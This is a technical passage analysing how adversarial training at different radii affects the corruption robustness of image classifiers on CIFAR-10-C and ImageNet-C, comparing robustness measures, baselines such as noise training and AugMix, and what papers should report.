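Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity radii from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and l2 radii from 0.01 to 1, and tested the networks on the 15 standard corruption types. The table shows the standard network, the best network for each norm, and one trained with AdvProp, which normalizes clean and adversarial images separately. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

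| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Accuracy gap | Retention | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 20.5 points | 78.4% | 5.18 |
| l-infinity, ε = 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.6 points | 88.6% | 2.58 |
| l2, ε = 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.2 points | 89.1% | 2.59 |
| AdvProp | 94.7% | 82.9% | 11.8 points | 87.5% | 3.23 |

Adversarial training with a small radius lowers clean accuracy by less than two points and raises corruption accuracy by more than eight, so it does better than standard training on every measure in the table. A WideResNet showed a similar gain, from 75.6% to 85.5% corruption accuracy with the best l2 radius. The table omits effective robustness, ρ, because calculating it requires a trend line for average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and the lines from Miller and colleagues are for single corruptions such as fog.

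The ranking of AdvProp and l-infinity training depends on the measure. AdvProp is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, but it has a larger gap, lower retention and a higher error ratio. It scores worse on these three measures because its advantage is larger on clean images (1.4 points) than on corrupted ones (0.2 points).

At the usual l-infinity radius of 8/255, corruption accuracy is 73.8%, slightly below the standard network's. Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of clean accuracy at large radii. Testing their network at only this radius would suggest that adversarial training doesn't help, although it did help the WideResNet that Ford and colleagues tested.

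Kireev and colleagues do not list clean accuracy at 8/255, but other work gives a rough idea. *SORA* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks at this radius with four fast methods. Three reached 79% to 81% clean accuracy and the fourth reached 87%. With 80% clean accuracy, the network at 8/255 would have a gap of about 6 points, a retention of 92% and an error ratio of 1.3, all better than at 1/255. With 87%, only the error ratio would be better. The gap is therefore probably smaller at 8/255 than at 1/255, even though accuracy on corrupted images is almost nine points lower.

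High clean accuracy at a large radius can also mean that the training failed. ATAS, a fast method in *SORA*, kept 83.9% clean accuracy at 16/255 but had only 8.9% accuracy under attack. In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist the quick attack used in training but not a more thorough one. To prevent it, Kireev and colleagues used ten attack steps at 8/255 and 10/255 instead of the single step they used for most radii, so those networks differ from the others in the training attack as well as in ε.

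### Which data the radius was chosen on

Kireev and colleagues chose each radius by its accuracy on the same 15 corruption types they report. Picking the best of seven or eight attempts makes the result look slightly better than it should, and the standard network had no comparable search. They note that many earlier papers chose their settings the same way.

To check the effect, they chose the radii again using the four extra corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning. Neither radius changed on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of the ImageNet classes, only the l-infinity radius changed, but corruption accuracy was still 47.7%.

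On CIFAR-10, every l2 radius from 0.05 to 0.2 gives between 81.9% and 83.4% corruption accuracy, at least seven points more than standard training, so any choice in this range would have led to the same conclusion. But the extra corruption types closely resemble the test types (speckle noise is similar to shot noise, for example), so the check doesn't show that the same radius would suit very different kinds of corruption.

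### Fog and contrast get worse at every radius

The average rises and then falls because the individual corruption types respond differently to ε. The l2 networks illustrate this:

| l2 radius | Noise (3 types) | Fog | Contrast | All 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 52.9% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 63.0% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| 0.1 | 81.6% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 79.4% |
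| 1 | 77.7% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 73.7% |

Accuracy on fog and contrast falls even at a training radius of 0.01 and keeps falling as the radius grows. The size of the change to the image does not explain this. At the highest severity, brightening moves CIFAR-10 images further in l2 distance than fog does (13.0 against 10.2), but training at a radius of 0.1 lowers accuracy on brightened images by only 1.3 points.

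About two thirds of the average gain at 0.1 comes from the three noise types. On the other twelve corruptions, accuracy rises by 3.7 points. Kireev and colleagues write that l2 training helps with all four groups of corruptions, but their figures show no gain on weather. Accuracy on fog, snow and frost averages 84.0% for the standard network and 83.7% for the adversarially trained one.

The best radius also varies by corruption type. It is zero for fog, contrast and brightness, about 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise. The networks trained at radii 0 and 1 have nearly the same average corruption accuracy, even though the radius-1 network is 25 points better on noise and 34 points worse on fog.

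### Twelve radii and two sets of clean accuracies

In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at every whole-number l-infinity radius from 1/255 to 12/255, and a WideResNet at every even one. Both did best on CIFAR-10-C at 2/255, the smallest radius used for the WideResNet. Averaged over 19 corruption types, the ResNet's accuracy there was 82.0% and the WideResNet's was 84.0%. The ResNet did almost as well at 1/255 (81.8%). By 12/255, the averages had fallen to 69.4% and 68.5%.

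Their standard networks are a poor baseline. The standard ResNet has 66.0% corruption accuracy and 85.6% clean accuracy, almost ten points less clean accuracy than the one from Kireev and colleagues. It trained for 50 epochs, while the adversarially trained networks trained for 200, and the listed schedule does not lower the learning rate until epoch 75. A baseline this weak can make adversarial training look better than it is. For example, fog accuracy appears to rise from 73.2% to 75.6% with adversarial training at 1/255, but the better-trained standard network of Kireev and colleagues reaches 88.5%.

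The adversarially trained networks can still be compared with each other if their clean accuracies are known, but the paper reports two conflicting sets. In the table that describes the ResNets, clean accuracy ranges from 83.2% to 88.8%, consistent with the text's statement that all the models are around 85%. In the tables on quantization, a defence that rounds a network's internal values, the same unmodified networks range from 92.3% at 1/255 to 76.5% at 12/255. Wherever the two sets disagree, they differ by a whole number of points (88.25% and 92.25%, for example), so a copying or editing error seems more likely than a second round of measurements.

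The second set is more believable. In the first, the ResNet trained at 1/255 is more accurate on JPEG-compressed images (88.9%) and brightened images (90.6%) than on clean ones (88.3%), but corruption rarely makes images easier to classify. Results under attack also support the second set. The WideResNet trained at 12/255 has 66.2% accuracy when the attacker can change each value by up to 4/255 and 71.2% when the limit is 2/255. Another increase of about five points would give 76% without an attack, which is much closer to the second set's 75.8% than to the first set's 82.8%.

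With the second set, the ResNet scores as follows:

| l-infinity radius | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Accuracy gap | Retention | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 92.3% | 81.8% | 10.5 points | 88.7% | 2.35 |
| 2/255 | 91.8% | 82.0% | 9.8 points | 89.3% | 2.20 |
| 4/255 | 89.1% | 80.2% | 8.9 points | 90.0% | 1.82 |
| 8/255 | 83.6% | 75.5% | 8.2 points | 90.2% | 1.50 |
| 12/255 | 76.5% | 69.4% | 7.1 points | 90.7% | 1.30 |

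Corruption accuracy is best at 2/255, and the other three measures are best at 12/255. A researcher who chose ε by the smallest gap would get a network with 12.6 points lower corruption accuracy. The WideResNet's gap also shrinks, from 9.4 points at 2/255 to about 7.4 at 12/255. With the first set of clean accuracies, the ResNet's gap would instead be smallest at 1/255 (6.5 points) and largest at 12/255 (14.1 points).

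The choice between the two sets also affects how to explain the decline at large radii. Sridhar and colleagues found the decline surprising and suggested that the network's ReLU units were a cause. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, so a corruption changes its behaviour most easily when the input is near zero. In networks trained at small radii, the average input to the final ReLU units was further from zero. That might contribute, but the second set allows a simpler explanation, which is that the networks get worse at classifying images in general. From 3/255 to 12/255, retention stays between 89.9% and 90.7%, so corruption accuracy falls almost in proportion to clean accuracy.

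Networks can also lose both clean and corruption accuracy without adversarial training. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) narrowed a bottleneck inside vision transformers, a type of image network, so that less information could pass through. Clean accuracy fell, and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2%.

Average retention is stable, but retention on individual corruptions changes with the training radius. As the radius increases from 1/255 to 12/255, the ResNet's retention on impulse noise rises from 75% to 92%, while its retention on fog falls from 82% to 69%.

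### Smaller gains on larger images

Kireev and colleagues repeated their search on ImageNet-100, whose images are 224 pixels on a side. The gains nearly disappear:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Mildest severity | Middle severity | Harshest severity | Corruption accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6% | 70.9% | 47.3% | 25.4% | 47.5% | 39.1 points |
| l-infinity, best radius | 86.5% | 70.6% | 46.5% | 27.4% | 47.7% | 38.8 points |
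| l2, best radius | 86.3% | 70.1% | 47.8% | 27.9% | 48.4% | 37.9 points |
| Fast PAT | 71.5% | 61.7% | 45.7% | 29.1% | 45.2% | 26.3 points |

The l2 network gains 0.9 points on average and the l-infinity network 0.2 points. Clean accuracy is almost the same for all three networks with ordinary or small-radius training, so the comparison is difficult because the differences are small, not because of the choice of measure. Kireev and colleagues report variation between repeated runs only for another method on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation was 0.2 points. A gain of 0.2 points from one network is therefore weak evidence of a benefit.

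Fast PAT is a form of adversarial training that limits how different two images look to a neural network, rather than how much their pixel values differ. Its gap is almost 13 points smaller than the standard network's, but its corruption accuracy is also lower. On the harshest corruptions, however, it does best of the four, so in this case a smaller gap did go with better performance. The comparison is imperfect because the Fast PAT network is a larger model, a ResNet-50, and was trained by other researchers.

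Adversarial training can still improve corruption robustness when combined with other methods. Kireev and colleagues developed a variant that also perturbs the network's internal activations. Adding it to AugMix raised corruption accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 52.3% to 54.8%, while clean accuracy went from 86.7% to 86.8%. The improvement holds under every measure that does not weight corruption types.

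### A sweep on full ImageNet

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s to find out whether habits such as relying on texture predict how well a network handles unfamiliar images. Their collection includes networks from an earlier study that were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 14 different nonzero radii, plus a standard network from the same study. All the networks went through the same image processing, and the results average 19 corruption types. A selection shows the pattern:

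| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Accuracy gap | Retention | Error ratio | ρ, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.8% | 40.9% | 34.9 points | 54.0% | 2.44 | −3 |
| l2, 0.03 | 75.8% | 42.1% | 33.6 points | 55.6% | 2.39 | −2 |
| l2, 0.25 | 74.1% | 42.0% | 32.1 points | 56.7% | 2.24 | +1 |
| l2, 1 | 70.4% | 38.8% | 31.6 points | 55.1% | 2.07 | +4 |
| l2, 5 | 56.1% | 30.7% | 25.5 points | 54.6% | 1.58 | +12 |
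| l-infinity, 1/255 | 72.0% | 38.8% | 33.2 points | 53.9% | 2.19 | +1 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 63.9% | 33.7% | 30.2 points | 52.8% | 1.83 | +8 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 25.8 points | 52.8% | 1.57 | +12 |

Among the l2 networks, corruption accuracy is highest at a radius of 0.03 and retention is highest at 0.25, while the gap, error ratio and ρ are all best at 5, the largest radius. The network trained at 5 has the highest effective robustness of the l2 group but the lowest corruption accuracy, ten percentage points below the standard network. None of the l-infinity networks is more accurate than the standard network on corrupted images, even the one trained at 0.5/255, which reaches 40.1%.

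The values of ρ use the line refitted to the standard models of Taori and colleagues. They are approximate because the two studies average slightly different sets of corruptions and because the line is uncertain at low clean accuracy. With the line through the seven networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, ρ still rises with ε, from about +4 for the standard network to +12 at an l2 radius of 5.

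A ResNet-50 without adversarial training can have a ρ similar to that of an adversarially trained one. One network in the collection first learned to match altered views of the same photograph, without labels, and then learned to classify images. With 100 epochs of label-free training, it has 68.9% clean accuracy and 37.8% corruption accuracy. The network adversarially trained at an l-infinity radius of 2/255 has 69.1% clean accuracy and 37.5% corruption accuracy. Both have a ρ of about +5, so at this level of clean accuracy, adversarial training did no better than a method designed for another purpose. The first network is not a pure baseline, though, because training on altered views often includes blur and colour changes, which may help with some corruptions.

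The largest gain in corruption accuracy from adversarial training, 1.2 points, is small compared with the gains from other methods. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts images by altering an image-to-image network, matches the standard network's clean accuracy of 75.8% and reaches 59.5% corruption accuracy. The gain from adversarial training may also be specific to the usual corruptions. Gavrikov and Keuper tested the networks on ten other corruption types, chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C. The standard network scored 39.7%, and the l2 networks with radii up to 0.5 scored between 39.2% and 40.2%.

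The data include only one network per radius. Between l2 radii of 0.03 and 0.25, corruption accuracy falls and rises again within half a point, so the data do not determine the best radius precisely. The large declines at radii of 1 and above are much clearer.

The clean accuracy lost at a given radius also depends on the architecture. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports clean accuracies for four architectures trained on ImageNet-100 at l2 radii up to 3. At a radius of 0.25, three of the four stayed within 0.3 points of their standard versions, while a VGG-16 lost 2.5 points. At a radius of 3, the VGG-16 lost 16.1 points and a DenseNet-161 lost 7.0, although their standard versions were less than a point apart.

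## Which comparisons are fair for which question

People compare the corruption robustness of two models for different reasons, and a measure that suits one purpose can mislead for another. An engineer may need to decide which model to deploy. A researcher may want to know whether a training method makes a network more robust than expected from its clean accuracy. Someone debugging a model wants to know why it fails on corrupted images.

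| Question | What to compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which model to deploy | Clean and corruption accuracy, weighted by how often inputs are corrupted | Requires an estimate of real conditions |
| Whether a method adds robustness beyond accuracy | ρ (distance above the trend line) together with τ (change in corruption accuracy), or models with equal clean accuracy | Depends on what accuracy one expects without the method |
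| Why a model fails | Accuracy per corruption type and severity, accuracy gap, images that both models get right when clean | Does not show which model is better |

Models can be compared for deployment by their plain accuracies, without a theory of how robustness should scale with clean accuracy. mCE is a poor substitute because its weights come from AlexNet's errors, which have nothing to do with the conditions in which a particular camera will be used.

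The accuracy gap is more useful for diagnosis. It equals the share of images that the model classifies correctly only when they are clean, minus the usually small share that it classifies correctly only when they are corrupted. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a clean error of 39.5% and a corruption error of 70.9%. Up to 56% of its errors on corrupted images could therefore be on images it also gets wrong when they are clean, compared with at most 39% for the standard ResNet-50. Improving its general accuracy might help it as much as protecting it against noise or fog.

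A gap above zero on ImageNet-C is not always a defect, because the harshest corruptions can make an image unrecognizable to people too. Taori and colleagues reason that an ideal classifier would have almost no gap, but they apply this to natural test sets whose images people have checked and can still label.

### Clean accuracy as a confounder or a consequence

Taori and colleagues call clean accuracy a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them look more closely related than they are. If one group of networks classifies better for reasons unrelated to its training method, it will also do better on corrupted images, and a careless reader may credit the training method.

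Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and this loss is one of the ways the training affects corruption accuracy. Controlling for clean accuracy therefore removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure.

The total effect of a method is the change in corruption accuracy when the method is added and clean accuracy is allowed to change too. It equals τ if the two networks differ only in that method. The direct effect is the change that would remain if clean accuracy had stayed the same, and the change in ρ estimates it.

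Anyone choosing a training method needs to know the total effect, because the loss of clean accuracy comes with the method. The direct effect matters more for research. If the direct effect is positive but the total effect is negative, it may be worth looking for a version of the method that keeps clean accuracy high, as AdvProp largely does.

Controlling for clean accuracy is also sensible when the models come from different groups. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit with benchmark results, lists four adversarially trained ResNet-50s with clean accuracies from 55.6% to 65.1%. All four have the same architecture, so much of this spread probably comes from differences in training procedure. Low corruption accuracy in the weakest model would therefore be poor evidence against adversarial training in general.

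The control is also useful for methods that raise clean accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix has 77.5% clean accuracy and 48.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.1% and 39.2% for the standard network. The line through the seven networks of Hendrycks and Dietterich predicts a gain of about two points from the higher clean accuracy, so clean accuracy does not explain most of the nine-point improvement.

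The difficulty with direct effects is that nobody can set a network's clean accuracy without changing something else about it. One has to assume what the loss of clean accuracy alone would have done to corruption accuracy. The table applies three simple assumptions to the standard and l2-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Kireev and colleagues and to the two ResNet-50s:

| Effect on corruption accuracy | CIFAR-10, l2 training | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
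|---|---|---|
| Total effect | +8.8 points | −10.1 points |
| Direct effect, assuming constant retention | +10.0 | −2.1 |
| Direct effect, assuming a constant gap | +10.3 | +5.5 |
| Direct effect, assuming a constant error ratio | +16.6 | impossible |

The last entry is impossible because a constant error ratio would give the ResNet-50 a corruption error above 100%. The direct effect is positive under every assumption on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but its sign is uncertain on ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 15.6 points.

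The direct effect may also describe a network that nobody can build, one that gains the robustness without losing clean accuracy. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training makes a classifier ignore weak features, which both protects it from attack and lowers its clean accuracy. Real networks may behave similarly.

Taori and colleagues require both ρ and τ to be positive, so they do not rely on the controlled comparison alone. The disagreement therefore matters most when an author reports only ρ or only τ. Taori and colleagues also warn that expected accuracy may depend on properties other than clean accuracy, such as architecture, which is a reason to prefer comparisons within one architecture.

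### Training the same network with and without the method

The best way to measure a training method's total effect is to train one architecture twice on the same data, changing only the method. Kireev and colleagues come close. Except for the larger networks in a separate comparison, all their CIFAR-10 networks are 18-layer ResNets trained for 150 epochs with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. They alter the training images only by mirroring and cropping, unless the method under test adds something else.

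Even so, equal settings do not give both networks equal resources. Standard training took 0.8 hours on one graphics processor and adversarial training took 1.3 hours, so the standard network could have trained for about 60% longer without using more processor time than the adversarial one. The search over perturbation radii also gave adversarial training an advantage in tuning. A shared recipe can also suit one network better than the other, so tuning each separately may be fairer.

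The results of Mao and colleagues show how much implementation can matter. They retrained several published methods and compared their versions with the originals:

| Method and network | Version | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp, ResNet-50 | original | 77.0% | 70.8 |
| AdvProp, ResNet-50 | retrained | 76.6% | 77.6 |
| DrViT-S, a vision transformer | original | 77.0% | 56.9 |
| DrViT-S, a vision transformer | retrained | 80.7% | 50.0 |

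An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7. The original AdvProp network does clearly better than this and the retrained one slightly worse, although the clean accuracies of the two AdvProp networks differ by less than half a point. The result of comparing a single pair of networks can therefore depend as much on the implementation as on the method, and controlling for clean accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

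### Lowering the standard model's clean accuracy

To estimate the direct effect, a researcher can weaken a standard model until its clean accuracy matches that of the adversarially trained one. Three ways of doing so are to use a smaller network, train on less data, or stop training early. Each has its own side effects:

- A smaller network has a different architecture, which may respond differently to blur or noise.
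- A network trained on fewer photographs sees less variety in lighting and weather, which could lower its corruption accuracy for reasons unrelated to its clean accuracy.
- A network stopped early may still fluctuate from one epoch to the next. Choosing the epoch that happens to match on the test set can select a lucky or unlucky moment.

In earlier experiments with less data and early stopping, networks stayed on the trend line for several natural shifts and for fog, but those findings don't cover all 15 corruption types. A careful study would weaken the standard network in more than one way. If the weakened networks have similar corruption accuracy, the choice of method hardly matters; otherwise, the spread in their accuracies measures the uncertainty in the direct effect.

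It is usually worse to match clean accuracy in the other direction, by giving the adversarially trained model a stronger architecture. The best adversarially trained model of Mao and colleagues, a Swin-B transformer, has 75.1% clean accuracy, close to that of a standard ResNet-50. But Swin-B is a larger and newer architecture, which could account for any advantage on corrupted images.

Comparing whole curves is more informative. A researcher can train adversarially at many radii, train standard networks of many sizes or on many amounts of data, and plot corruption accuracy against clean accuracy for both groups. If the adversarial curve is higher at every clean accuracy both groups reach, adversarial training adds robustness beyond what clean accuracy explains over that range. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much clean accuracy the user can give up.

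The published sweeps over ε vary the radius but include just one standard network per architecture, so they cover only half of this design. Completing it would require many more training runs. The curve for standard networks also depends on how the researcher weakens them, so this design reduces the problem of choosing a baseline but does not remove it.

### Scoring only images that both models get right

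Another approach leaves the two models unchanged and tests them only on images that both label correctly when clean. The researcher corrupts these images and counts how many each model still labels correctly. Both models start from 100%, so the difference in their clean accuracy no longer directly affects the score.

A made-up example with 1,000 images shows what this corrects. The standard and adversarially trained models both label 600 clean images correctly, the standard model alone labels another 160 correctly, and neither labels the remaining 240 correctly. After corruption, each model still labels 300 of the 600 shared images correctly. The standard model also labels 40 of its extra 160 correctly, which are harder images.

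| Measure | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76% | 60% |
| Corruption accuracy | 34% | 30% |
| Accuracy gap | 42 points | 30 points |
| Retention | 45% | 50% |
| Accuracy on the 600 shared images | 50% | 50% |

The gap and retention favour the adversarially trained model, although it handles no group of images better. Its retention is higher only because it misclassifies the harder images even when they are clean, while the standard model classifies them correctly when clean but gets most of them wrong when corrupted. The two models tie on the images that both classify correctly when clean.

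This score is unsuitable for choosing a model because it ignores the 40 additional corrupted images that the standard model gets right. The shared images are also easier than average. The set of shared images changes with every pair of models, so scores from different papers are not comparable. Requiring many models to be correct on the same images can leave few images.

The method also fails to detect a classifier that always answers "goldfish". The shared set then contains at most the 50 goldfish images in the ImageNet validation set, and the classifier still labels all of them correctly after corruption.

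Readers can't calculate this score from published averages. For two ResNet-50s with clean accuracies of 76.1% and 60.5%, the shared set of images that both classify correctly could contain anywhere from 36.6% to 60.5% of the test images. Calculating the exact figure requires each model's prediction for each image.

### How often inputs must be corrupted

For deployment, the important quantity is accuracy on the expected mixture of inputs. If a share $q$ of them is corrupted, a model's overall accuracy is

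$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{corruption accuracy}.$$

Compared with the standard network, the l2-trained CIFAR-10 network of Kireev and colleagues loses 1.5 points on clean inputs and gains 8.8 on corrupted ones. The two are equally accurate when

$$1.5\,(1-q)=8.8\,q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{1.5}{1.5+8.8}\approx 14.6\%.$$

Adversarial training is the better choice if more than about 15% of inputs are corrupted. The same calculation for two other methods in the study gives:

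| Training | All clean | 5% corrupted | Half corrupted | All corrupted | Overtakes the standard network at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 94.1% | 84.9% | 74.6% | |
| Adversarial, l2 | 93.6% | 93.1% | 88.5% | 83.4% | 15% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 92.8% | 89.1% | 85.0% | 15% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 94.6% | 90.8% | 86.6% | about 1% |

The l2 network beats the standard one in many settings, but AugMix beats it in all of them. A comparison with the standard network alone would not have shown this.

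"Corrupted" here means an equal mixture of the benchmark's 15 corruption types and five severities, which few real cameras will produce. If all the corrupted inputs are noisy, the l2 network overtakes the standard one when about 5% of inputs are corrupted, because it gains almost 29 points on noise. If they are all foggy, it never overtakes the standard network, because it is 11 points worse on fog. An engineer who knows which conditions to expect should repeat the calculation with the accuracies for those corruption types.

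The break-even point also depends on how serious each kind of error is. If an error on a corrupted image is ten times as serious as an error on a clean one, the break-even point for the average mixture falls from 15% to under 2%.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the ImageNet comparison trails the standard network by 15.6 points on clean inputs and 10.1 on corrupted ones, so it is less accurate on any mixture of the two. Its smaller gap between clean and corrupted accuracy and its better relative mCE do not help a user here. It could still be the right choice against an attacker. Under the l-infinity attack that Rusak and colleagues ran, it kept 58.5% accuracy, compared with 18.1% for the standard network.

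Some systems also use a model's confidence, for example by sending low-confidence images to a person. Kireev and colleagues therefore measured expected calibration error, the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it was 16.6% for the standard network, 10.5% for the l2 network and 6.9% for AugMix. On ImageNet-100, the results were more mixed, with 10.0% for standard training, 9.4% for l2 training and 12.4% for l-infinity training.

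Calibration error has a similar weakness to the accuracy gap, because a network that assigns equal probability to every class is perfectly calibrated but useless. On CIFAR-10, calibration error tends to keep falling as the radius grows, even after corruption accuracy starts to decline, so it should be reported alongside accuracy, not in place of it.

### Noise training as a baseline

Adding random noise to training images is cheaper than adversarial training, so a useful test is whether adversarial training does better than this alternative. Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on batches in which half the images had Gaussian noise:

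| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Part of the noise-trained network's ten-point gain over the standard one comes from training on a test corruption. The last column excludes all three noise types, because training on one can help with the others. On the remaining twelve types, the noise-trained network still gains 4.8 points over the standard one, while its clean accuracy is 0.2 points lower. Its overall accuracy is therefore higher once more than about 4% of inputs have these corruptions. It also beats the adversarially trained network in every column, by about 15 points in both the first and last.

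The results depend on the noise used in training. In another version, Rusak and colleagues drew the noise strength from the five levels used in ImageNet-C. That network did almost as well on the full benchmark (49.2%) but reached only 45.2% when the noise types were excluded from the benchmark. More of the gain therefore came from the noise types when training was closer to the test conditions. A network they trained with speckle noise, one of the four extra corruption types, reached 46.4% on the full benchmark.

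On CIFAR-10, a poorly designed noise baseline would make l2 adversarial training look better than training with noise. When Kireev and colleagues added noise of a fixed strength to every training image, corruption accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 83.4% for l2 adversarial training. When they added noise to only half the images, it was 85.0%. They found that the network trained only on noisy images had adapted to that noise strength and had a higher loss at both weaker and stronger levels. Including clean images largely solved this problem.

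There is a reasonable case for adversarial training despite these results. Its gain on CIFAR-10 comes without training on any of the test corruptions, whereas the noise-trained networks were trained on one of them. For this reason, Kireev and colleagues present their noise results only as an illustration. They also report that noise training lowered accuracy on the weather and digital groups, at least in the version they examined in detail. But AugMix does better than l2 training on both clean and corrupted images, and its overlap with the test corruptions is less obvious, though Rusak and colleagues note that one of its operations, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks similar to JPEG compression.

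The ImageNet comparison is also imperfectly matched. The noise-trained network started from an already trained standard network, while the adversarially trained one came from another group that used its own training recipe. The 15-point difference is too large for this mismatch to make adversarial training at that radius look attractive, but a fairer comparison would use a small radius and the same starting network.

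### What recent papers and leaderboards report

Many recent papers compare adversarially trained models only with one another. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Adv-DPNP, which assigns each class a reference point in the network's internal representation and trains the network to place both clean and adversarial images near the point for their class. Training updates these points using only clean images.

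They compare Adv-DPNP with ordinary adversarial training and three variants of it, using ResNet-18s trained at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. Their corruption table contains only average accuracy over the 19 types of CIFAR-10-C. Another table lists clean accuracy, so the remaining measures can be calculated:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Accuracy gap | Retention | Error ratio |
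|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-DPNP | 84.6% | 76.7% | 7.9 points | 90.7% | 1.51 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.8% | 76.2% | 7.6 points | 90.9% | 1.47 |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 73.8% | 7.5 points | 90.7% | 1.40 |
| AT-HE | 80.3% | 73.2% | 7.1 points | 91.2% | 1.36 |
| MART | 79.6% | 69.0% | 10.6 points | 86.7% | 1.52 |

Adv-DPNP has the highest corruption accuracy, so among these five it is the best choice for images like those in the benchmark. It leads ordinary adversarial training by 0.57 points on corrupted images and 0.85 on clean ones, so these figures don't show any robustness beyond what its higher clean accuracy would explain. All five rank in the same order by corruption accuracy as by clean accuracy. AT-HE, however, is best on the other three measures.

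MART is the exception worth investigating because its corruption accuracy is four points lower than that of AT-HE, although their clean accuracy is similar. Lower clean accuracy explains little of that gap, so the comparison suggests that MART is less robust to corruption.

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also trained a standard ResNet-18, with 94.4% clean accuracy, but left it out of the corruption comparison, so readers can't tell whether any of the five methods improves on standard training. Using the 74.6% that Kireev and colleagues report for their standard ResNet-18 would be unsafe, because they average over 15 corruption types instead of 19 and use a different recipe. The comparison also lacks a noise-trained baseline and a network trained at a smaller radius, although small radii did much better in the earlier sweeps.

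Mao and colleagues' results don't allow this comparison because they report different metrics for different groups of models. For 25 adversarially trained ImageNet models, they list clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. For methods aimed at corruptions and other shifts, they list clean accuracy and mCE. They don't show how an adversarially trained ResNet-50 does on ImageNet-C, although their toolkit includes both tests. For the second group, readers also can't calculate the gap or retention exactly, because mCE is given without the error on each corruption type.

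RobustBench ranks models separately for attacks and for common corruptions, and lists clean accuracy in both rankings. Where a model has a corruption result, this is enough to calculate the average accuracy gap, but τ also requires a standard network with the same architecture, data and recipe. Mao and colleagues point out that RobustBench does not include implementations of the training methods, so a user cannot simply train the missing network with it. Bunzel's comparison gives clean accuracies for standard counterparts of the leaderboard's ImageNet models, but comparing corruption robustness also requires the counterparts' accuracies on corrupted images.

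Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that corruption tests should be a standard part of evaluating vision models. More testing would help, but reporting a single average for each new model would leave most of these ambiguities unresolved.

### The minimum a paper should report

A paper can let readers choose their own measure by publishing the underlying results. For ImageNet-C and similar benchmarks, the minimum is:

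- **Accuracies:** clean accuracy and accuracy for every corruption type at every severity. With 15 types and five severities, this is 76 numbers per model. They are sufficient for corruption accuracy, the gap, retention and the error ratio, and for mCE and relative mCE with any reference model whose errors are known.
- **A matched standard model:** the same 76 numbers for a network with the same architecture and data and an equally careful recipe. These allow readers to calculate τ and the break-even share of corrupted inputs. For ρ, the paper should also name the standard models behind the trend line and give their accuracies.
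- **A simple alternative:** the same numbers for a well-tuned network trained with noise or AugMix, including a result without any corruption types that overlap its training.
- **Training details:** the norm and radius, the data used to choose them, all image alterations, the amount of computation, and the variation between repeated runs.
- **Test details:** which corruption types the average includes, and whether the images came from the published files or the researchers generated them in memory.

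Scoring models on shared images also requires each model's predicted label for every image. The full ImageNet validation set and its 75 corrupted versions require 3.8 million labels per model, which fit in a file of a few megabytes.
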